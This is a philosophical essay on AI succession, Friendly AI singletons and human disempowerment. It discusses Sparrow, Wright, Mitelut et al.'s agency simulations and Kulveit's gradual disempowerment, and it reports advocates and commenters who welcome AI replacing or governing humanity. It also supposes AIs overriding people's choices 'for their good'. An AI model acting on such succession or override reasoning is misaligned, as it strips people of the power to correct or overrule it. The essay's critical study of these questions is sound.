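In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that artificial offspring could make present lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after ours. People who want successors for this reason may not mind who they are, as long as someone comes after us. If most people felt this way on reflection, Nesov's Friendly AI would also favour successors.

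Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on machines that learn from experience, relies more on inevitability. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. He concluded that succession by AIs or enhanced humans will follow. A Friendly singleton would be an exception to the first claim, so Sutton's argument assumes that nobody will build one. The argument also doesn't show that succession would be good. Sutton defends that view separately, with a history of the universe in which dust gave rise to stars, planets to life, and life to beings that design other beings.

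Sutton suggested that people could choose to regard AIs as their offspring or be horrified by them. Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and that kinship would not make anyone comfortable handing them the future. Patel is right, and his point also counts against trusting any successor just because it descended from humans. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary, but in *The future of AI* (2026) he still urged people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves.

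By 2026 these ideas had spread well beyond philosophy journals. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. According to an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the symposium's organiser, Daniel Faggella, says such an AI should be so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" it, rather than humanity, to determine the future of life.

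Technology executives' positions have been less clear. In 2017 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people could either merge with digital intelligence or serve as its "biological bootloader" and fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts this with his later statement that OpenAI wants to build tools for people and "not entities to replace them". Elon Musk called himself "pro-human" in a quarrel with Larry Page of Google in 2015. But on 5 October 2026, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a biological bootloader. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humanity, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus was terrified.

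### Whose judgment decides

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander would accept some successors to humanity. He would want them to be conscious, separate individuals who care about such things as art and philosophy. Even then, he would object to their taking over by force. He imagines a fleet of aliens, more advanced than humans, coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources, and bets that even Page would want humanity to defend itself. Alexander doesn't think self-defence would be prejudice, any more than it was racist of Native Americans to want to survive English colonists. In his view, the rights to life, liberty and property matter more than which side has the better minds.

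Replacement by force is a clear case, but the example is less useful for judging successors whom people invite in. In that case, Alexander seems willing to defer a great deal to a good enough machine. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, reports with dismay that Alexander has since written that people should ask a perfectly wise and benevolent superintelligence to arrange the universe as it sees fit.

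Joe Carlsmith points out in his essays on otherness and control (2024) that if a small difference in values is enough to ruin the future, people should also fear what other people would want on reflection. A future full of humans could be as alien to a particular person as one full of AIs.

Nesov differs from the advocates of succession in his choice of judge. Shiller asks how good the successors' lives would be. Nesov asks what human preference favours, and the successors' happiness matters to him only as far as that preference takes it into account. The two standards often agree, but not always:

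| Successors' lives compared with human lives | What people would favour on reflection | Nesov's standard | Shiller's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | Successors | Successors | Successors |
| Much better | Human descendants | Human descendants | Successors, without force |
| Worse | Successors | Successors | Human descendants |

Faggella's test is closer to Nesov's standard than his talk of a worthy successor suggests, because the test depends on what "you" would prefer. But Nesov would accept only a preference that survived unlimited thought, and a person moved by speeches to prefer a successor might change his mind the next day.

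Survey evidence suggests that people today would not choose such a future. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a survey in which Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia, and the respondents did not find them attractive. Nesov would give this stated preference little weight, but a strong attachment to human life might survive reflection as easily as it might dissolve. Shiller asks people to set that attachment aside as a bias before they judge his argument. A Friendly AI could do this for them only if they would have done it themselves.

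## What people lose when they no longer decide

A Friendly AI could leave the world full of recognisable, contented human beings and still make all their important decisions for them. A town council might meet every Tuesday and find that a machine has already decided everything on its agenda. Everyone in the town would still be alive and the councillors would still hold their seats, but they could complain that the town no longer governs itself. Telling them that the machine is a different kind of thing from a person wouldn't answer that complaint.

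What have they lost, if the drains and bus routes are the ones they would have chosen? That depends on whether one cares about getting good results, making one's own choices, or not living under somebody else's power. These usually go together, but three imaginary farmers can pull them apart:

| | Good harvest | Picks his own crops | Nobody can overrule him at will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant whose easygoing landlord could evict him tomorrow | Yes | Yes | No |
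| Member of a cooperative who lost the vote on what to plant | Yes | No | Yes |
| Freeholder with poor judgment | No | Yes | Yes |

A tenant farmer can plant what he likes only because his landlord allows it. A member of a farming cooperative may have to grow barley after voting for beans, but that decision required a majority, and he can propose beans again next spring. A Friendly AI that worked would provide the harvest, and it might let people choose their crops. It is harder to say whether they would have any power over its decisions, as the cooperative's member does, because nobody could overrule a singleton, a single agent with the highest decision-making power.

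### A kind owner

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if computers ever took control, people might, with luck, become the computers' pets. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow used this remark to argue that a Friendly AI would be no more than a kind owner.

He relies on republicanism, an old tradition in political thought whose leading modern defender is Philip Pettit. Republicans reject the common view that people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want, because a slave with an indulgent master may do as he pleases all day and is still a slave. For Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary in this sense if it is up to whoever does it and nothing forces them to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people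 see them. It need not be random or cruel.

Sparrow's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. People are free only if nothing dominates them.
2. A power over people dominates them unless they can contest what it does, and can stop it if it won't listen.
3. A superintelligent AI could interfere in any human choice and defeat any human attempt to stop it.
4. Making the AI friendly changes what it wants to do to people, but not what it is able to do.
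5. So people living with a Friendly AI would not be free.

The claim that nobody could stop the AI comes from Yudkowsky and the others Sparrow criticises. Nesov could not deny it, but rwallace could, since rwallace expected people to keep correcting many limited systems.

Sparrow considers whether the AI might act as an executive that carries out whatever people decide after discussion. He sees some merit in this idea, but citizens of a free state need to be able to remove their government as well as put their case to it. An AI that listened to everyone but that no one could overrule would give them only the chance to be heard.

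Sparrow also applies Pettit's eyeball test, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. He expects that people would humour a superintelligent AI as dogs humour their owners, in case it stopped treating them well. This is less persuasive against Nesov's version. Flattery works on an owner who has moods, but an AI that acted on reflective preference would treat people the same whether they flattered it or were rude to it. People who understood this could stop pandering to it, though they would still depend on it as much as before.

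Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to do AI research. He allows that it might sometimes be right to accept life as a pet, but he would count that as a misfortune. A critic can reply that the tenant farmer minds his position only because his landlord's mood may change, and a Friendly AI's would not change.

### Whether something without a will can dominate

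Defenders of Friendly AI can use this difference to argue that the machine would not be people's master. Interfering arbitrarily means interfering as one pleases, and a machine that only carries out human preferences has no wishes of its own to follow. It might still endanger people, as a river endangers those who live in a valley it could flood.

Sparrow grants that people might keep their freedom if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to harm them. A guarantee that it will never harm them isn't enough for him when it could still choose to. He doubts that anyone could make a superintelligence incapable of wanting to harm people. He also points out that fixing its motives would increase the danger if its idea of people's interests differed from their own.

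Suppose a kindly slaveholder takes a drug that permanently removes any wish to harm his slaves. They no longer have to fear that he will turn cruel, which is a great relief. Then one of them, a woman of thirty, decides to walk to the coast and look for her brother. The slaveholder sincerely believes the journey would be bad for her, so he locks the gate. She thinks he is wrong, but she can't leave, and she has no court to appeal to.

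The law is a more favourable comparison. A speed limit has no will, and few drivers feel enslaved by it. But drivers can dispute a fine, campaign for a different limit and vote out the people who set it. If a long-dead emperor had instead fixed the traffic laws permanently and left indestructible machines to enforce them, drivers would have no living master, and the laws might be excellent. Still, the drivers wouldn't govern their own roads, and if a new kind of vehicle made one of the laws absurd, they would have to put up with it. So the reply may show that "domination" is the wrong word for life under a Friendly AI without answering most of the complaint.

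The AI may also carry out someone else's will, as a mantrap does for the landowner who sets it. If a small team chose how the AI worked out human preference, everyone else would have to live with that decision, even after the team had lost all control of the AI.

Nesov preferred to compare a Friendly singleton with the laws of physics. A later LessWrong post, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, makes the same comparison. It argues that people obey physical law in every detail without physics coercing their will, and that a superintelligence could likewise govern the world while weaker minds made decisions that were really their own. It adds that such a system might have non-coercion as one of its aims.

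Gravity, however, pulls on the woman walking to the coast in the same way whether or not she will regret the journey. A machine that stopped her because it predicted she would regret it would be responding to her in particular, as the slaveholder did. The comparison with physics suits an AI that set a few general limits, such as making murder impossible, and otherwise left people alone, but it fits an AI that judged each decision on its merits much less well.

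### A patient who refuses

An AI that never forced anyone might still be built on the wrong idea of what a person is. Wright (2023) raises this objection in *Humanity Compatible* to Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that learn human preferences. Wright considers the proposal an important advance, since a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask before it acts. But Russell models people as trying to satisfy their preferences. Wright instead follows Immanuel Kant, who held that people can also act because they see that something is right, and that their moral and legal rights are based on this capacity.

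In Wright's example, a patient refuses a treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows the treatment would be good for her overall. On the economic view of preference, she must be making some mistake that better information would correct. Wright thinks it more natural to say that she knows what she ought to do and is giving in to fear, as people often do. An AI that satisfied preferences might decide that she "really" wants the treatment and then force or manipulate her into having it. A Kantian AI would recognise that she needs the treatment for her own happiness, which she does want, but it wouldn't pretend she had chosen the treatment. It would respect her refusal first, and only then try to help her overcome her fear.

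Nesov could say that his AI would leave her alone too, if people would object on reflection to forced treatment. Wright anticipates this reply and says that the machine would then, at best, be treating her like a child who won't take her medicine. For a Kantian, her right to refuse doesn't depend on how good the drug is, whereas the AI would weigh the wrong of forcing her against the value of the treatment. Suppose it counts the wrong as 80 and the treatment as 60. It will respect her refusal, but if a better drug raises the value of the treatment to 100, it will force her to have it.

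A defender could treat forcing her as so serious a wrong that no benefit outweighs it. If people would want that on reflection, the two machines would behave alike in this case. They would still act for different reasons, because one would respect her refusal only as long as human preference favoured doing so. Wright thinks the reasons matter in the long run. Powerful machines that treated people merely as bundles of preferences might help them become happy animals, and Wright believes people should aim higher.

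### How advice can use up choices

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that a helpful AI could gradually reduce people's power to choose even if it never coerced or lied to anyone. They use agency to mean, roughly, having good options in the future and being able to act on them. They argue that giving people what they intend won't protect their agency, because an AI's advice also changes what they later intend. People also can't rely on noticing the loss, since experiments show that someone can feel in control of an outcome they don't control.

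They illustrate the argument with three simulations. In each, a simulated person repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally good in the long run. In the simplest, the person picks at random 10,000 times while an AI watches and estimates what each option is worth. After every result, it moves its estimate for that option a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. The right-hand column shows how often, averaged over ten runs, each option looked best to it:

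| Chance of a reward | Size of reward | Average reward per try | How often the AI ranked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 23% |
| 25% | 4 | 1 | 28% |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 18% |

An unbiased adviser would have favoured each option a quarter of the time. The AI's preferences come from luck and how it learns. When the 1% option pays out, the AI's estimate of its value rises by about 10, then shrinks by a tenth with each failure, dropping below 1 after 22 failures in a row. The option therefore looks excellent briefly and worthless most of the time.

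The next simulation has no AI. The value the person places on each option drifts at random, but over 10,000 steps he continues to choose all four about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that recommends the option it predicts the person will value most, which slightly raises the value he places on that option. This effect is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but the person ends up choosing a single option nearly all the time.

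A nudge this small matters because it always points the same way, like the push that competition gives to values. If each random shift had size 1, nudges of 0.005 per step would raise a value by 50 over 10,000 steps, while the random shifts would typically move it about 100 up or down. And the more the person comes to value an option, the more often the AI recommends it.

By the end of this simulation, the person was collecting a much larger total reward than he would have without the AI, but he had lost options. Mitelut and colleagues call that loss catastrophic, although someone who cared only about results would call the outcome a success.

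In another version, the AI saw only the person's original values, with no updates. This is a little like Nesov's proposal, in which the AI follows human preference as it stood at the start. The person still lost options, though more slowly, because the AI was still nudging him. Mitelut and colleagues preserved all four options only by putting a hard limit on how far the AI could shift a value, which they admit is a trivial result. The simulations show that such a process is possible, but not how strong it would be in life, because the size of the nudge was an assumption and the simulated person had no inborn drives or friends to pull his values back.

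Mitelut and colleagues want future AIs to measure their effect on agency separately from their success at the task, and to count losses heavily. They propose a formula for this. If *f* is the value of a goal that remains open to someone after an action, the AI should add up *f* for all her goals, but first multiply it by a penalty factor, ζ, for every goal that the action made less attainable. Suppose a woman could paint, travel or open a shop, and set ζ at −2:

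| | Painting | Travel | Shop | Simple total | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI acts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| AI nearly closes off travel and the shop | 12 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 8 |
| AI closes them off completely | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The penalty correctly turns the near-closure from a gain into a loss. But it multiplies what is left of a goal, so it has no effect when nothing is left, and the AI does better by removing her options altogether. Subtracting a penalty for the amount lost would fix this. Two of her three options can disappear from a formula designed to protect them, which is a small example of how hard it is to write such a value down.

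### If people want to decide

Advocates of Friendly AI answer all these critics by arguing that an AI that preserved human preference would let people make their own decisions if they value doing so, because that value is part of their preference.

rwallace's objection to a genie that kept people alive against their will shows how this is meant to work. In the thread under *The problem of pseudofriendliness*, Nesov answered him that the AI "can compute its ifs". It could rank a man's living willingly above his dying by choice, and his dying by choice above his living under restraint. An AI with that ranking might try to persuade a man who wanted to die, and would then let him go.

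On this argument, a friendly AI would not do everything for everybody, but it is less clear how much it would leave for people to decide. Suppose a council is choosing the height of a flood barrier, and the AI predicts that forty people will drown in thirty years' time because of the council's choice. If the AI steps in whenever lives are at stake, the council will be left with only minor decisions, such as what to plant in the flower beds. If it holds back, forty people will die from a mistake it could have prevented. People presumably want some balance between self-government and safety, but nobody knows what that balance is, and the AI would be the one to work it out.

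The answer also misses part of what rwallace said. He would not license any entity to use force on a man who wanted to die. Nesov's AI would have the power to use force, and would refrain because its calculation happened to favour letting him die. Until 1870, English law gave a married woman's wages to her husband. Many husbands no doubt let their wives keep the money, and the new law may have changed nothing in those couples' daily lives, but the wives no longer needed their husbands' permission to keep what they earned.

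A defender may object that everyone's freedom depends on other people's restraint. A small religious minority can worship in peace because the majority allows it. That is true, but the majority consists of millions of people who disagree about other things, need one another's cooperation and can lose the next election. A minority can look for allies among them, but under a singleton it would have nobody else to turn to.

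People might decide on reflection that they don't want to live by an AI's permission, however generous it was. An AI that followed this preference would have to give them a reliable way to stop it. They could then use that power foolishly, and their values could drift again. Strengthening their power to overrule the AI therefore makes it less able to preserve their preferences.

Even people who care only about results may want to keep such a veto. Suppose they overrule the AI in a hundred disagreements, and the AI was right in ninety-nine of them. They lose ninety-nine benefits and avoid one mistake. That leaves them worse off if the disagreements are all about bus routes. But the veto is worth having if the one mistake would have done more harm than the ninety-nine benefits combined would have done good. The veto is therefore most valuable for decisions that nobody could reverse.

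*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* doubts that people will have much choice about living under such a power. It assumes that any surviving human future will be under superintelligent governance, whether AIs seize control or people build one that serves them. It thinks AIs that cared even slightly about people could give them excellent lives while keeping nearly all of some four billion reachable galaxies. Its objection is that people would then lack the matter and energy to grow into minds as powerful as the ones in charge. Republicans should care about this too, because becoming an equal is the surest way to stop being someone's pet. One commenter called the arrangement very fragile, because he thought people would die out if the AIs valued them a little less and would get a real share of power if the AIs valued them a little more.

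### Who could authorise it, and who could take it back

A power that people couldn't resist might still be legitimate if they had agreed to it. Coherent extrapolated volition was supposed to leave humankind in charge in the end, but somebody would have to switch it on first. If 99.9% of eight billion people agreed, eight million would still have refused. Democracies often overrule larger minorities than that, but those minorities can organise and win later. People not yet born couldn't vote on the handover, whereas in an ordinary democracy they will get to vote later.

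The fact that people would have agreed to something on reflection is not enough to let an AI decide it for them. A surgeon may not operate on a sleeping neighbour just because the neighbour would have said yes if asked. Hypothetical consent can justify treating an unconscious patient, who can't be asked, but most people can be asked. The best evidence about what people would agree to might also be the AI's own prediction, in which case the AI's authority would depend on its own judgment.

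Even real consent has limits. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill denied that a person could validly sell himself into slavery, since he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. Ulysses is a better model for handing over decisions. He ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and they untied him once the ship had passed the island.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a loss of control becomes a disaster when people no longer influence where civilisation is going, even if they are numerous and prosperous. It argues that people needn't supervise everything machines do, as long as they can use suitable institutions to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. Their disempowerment is permanent only if they have also lost any realistic means of regaining their influence.

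People can keep the right to take back a decision but lose the ability to use it. A town may keep the legal right to switch off the AI that runs its waterworks, but after forty years nobody may remember how to work the pumps. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen without malice or any sudden leap in AI's abilities. Institutions begin to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more. People then get less practice and become worse at judging, until they can no longer contest the machines' decisions and the delegation becomes irreversible. To keep a handover revocable, people would have to go on doing some of the work themselves, even where they do it worse, much as pilots practise landing by hand.

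### Losing control without a singleton

People might avoid all this by never building a singleton and relying instead on many limited systems that they correct as they go, as rwallace recommended. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of such a world too, even if no AI plotted against them.

Economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the reason, though it goes unnoticed, is that these systems also need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government that needs taxes, skilled workers and willing soldiers has reasons to educate its citizens and listen to them, and even a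 tyrant needs guards, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

Institutions look after people partly because they depend on people's work. If AI did that work better and more cheaply, institutions would lose this reason. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. Trouble in one part of society would also spread to others. For example, companies that profited from replacing workers could spend the money lobbying against laws to protect workers. Firms and governments that kept people in charge on principle would fall behind those that didn't.

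Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people remain rich, perhaps richer than now, while their share of wealth and influence dwindles. They also describe a worse one in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because machines use these resources more profitably.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in people's actual use of language models, suggests that people will probably compete with other people who use AI before they have to compete with independent AIs. If teams that use AI win because they are faster, but their work reflects their members' values less well than unaided work would, important parts of the economy and culture could move away from human values even while people still hold the jobs.

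This argument undermines the hope that avoiding a singleton is enough to keep people in charge. It also shows how much Nesov's proposal would depend on the AI's goals. A Friendly singleton wouldn't need people's work, taxes or obedience, so it would serve them only because it had the right preference. If that preference were wrong, nothing else would make it serve them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this kind of forecast leaves out how people would respond. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, so in their account society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise, resist and fight over AI, partly because of what they believe is coming. Widespread fear of losing control could change events before anyone had lost it, just as a bank can fail only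 because its customers expect it to.

People have seldom accepted large upheavals quietly, which supports his view to some extent. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same changes would also weaken resistance. Strikes and mutinies work because employers need their workers and generals need their troops. If both sides are right, people will probably resist, and they are much more likely to succeed while their work is still hard to replace.

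Other critics deny that the milder outcome would be bad. One commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, which concerns a different paper, complains that "disempowerment" covers two very different futures, one in which people receive less than 1% of the world's income but live very well, and another in which they are poor and oppressed. The commenter expects something like the first and finds it acceptable. Another, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, would welcome a peaceful takeover in which AIs gained legal rights and people hired them to run society. A reader of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* does not object to people losing power if the system that replaces them is better and smarter, cares for its participants and lets them take part.

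Matthew Barnett, commenting under Kulveit's 2025 post *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that the aristocracy lost much of its influence as a result of the industrial revolution, and that few people now think this was bad. The comparison helps show that a group's declining share of power needn't be a tragedy for the world or for the group. But a duke's grandson could still vote, take his neighbours to court and stand for Parliament, and the people who now outnumbered him in the electorate were bound by the same laws. Whether a comfortable human minority among powerful machines would be in a similar position depends less on its income than on whether it could still do these things, and whether the machines would have to take notice.
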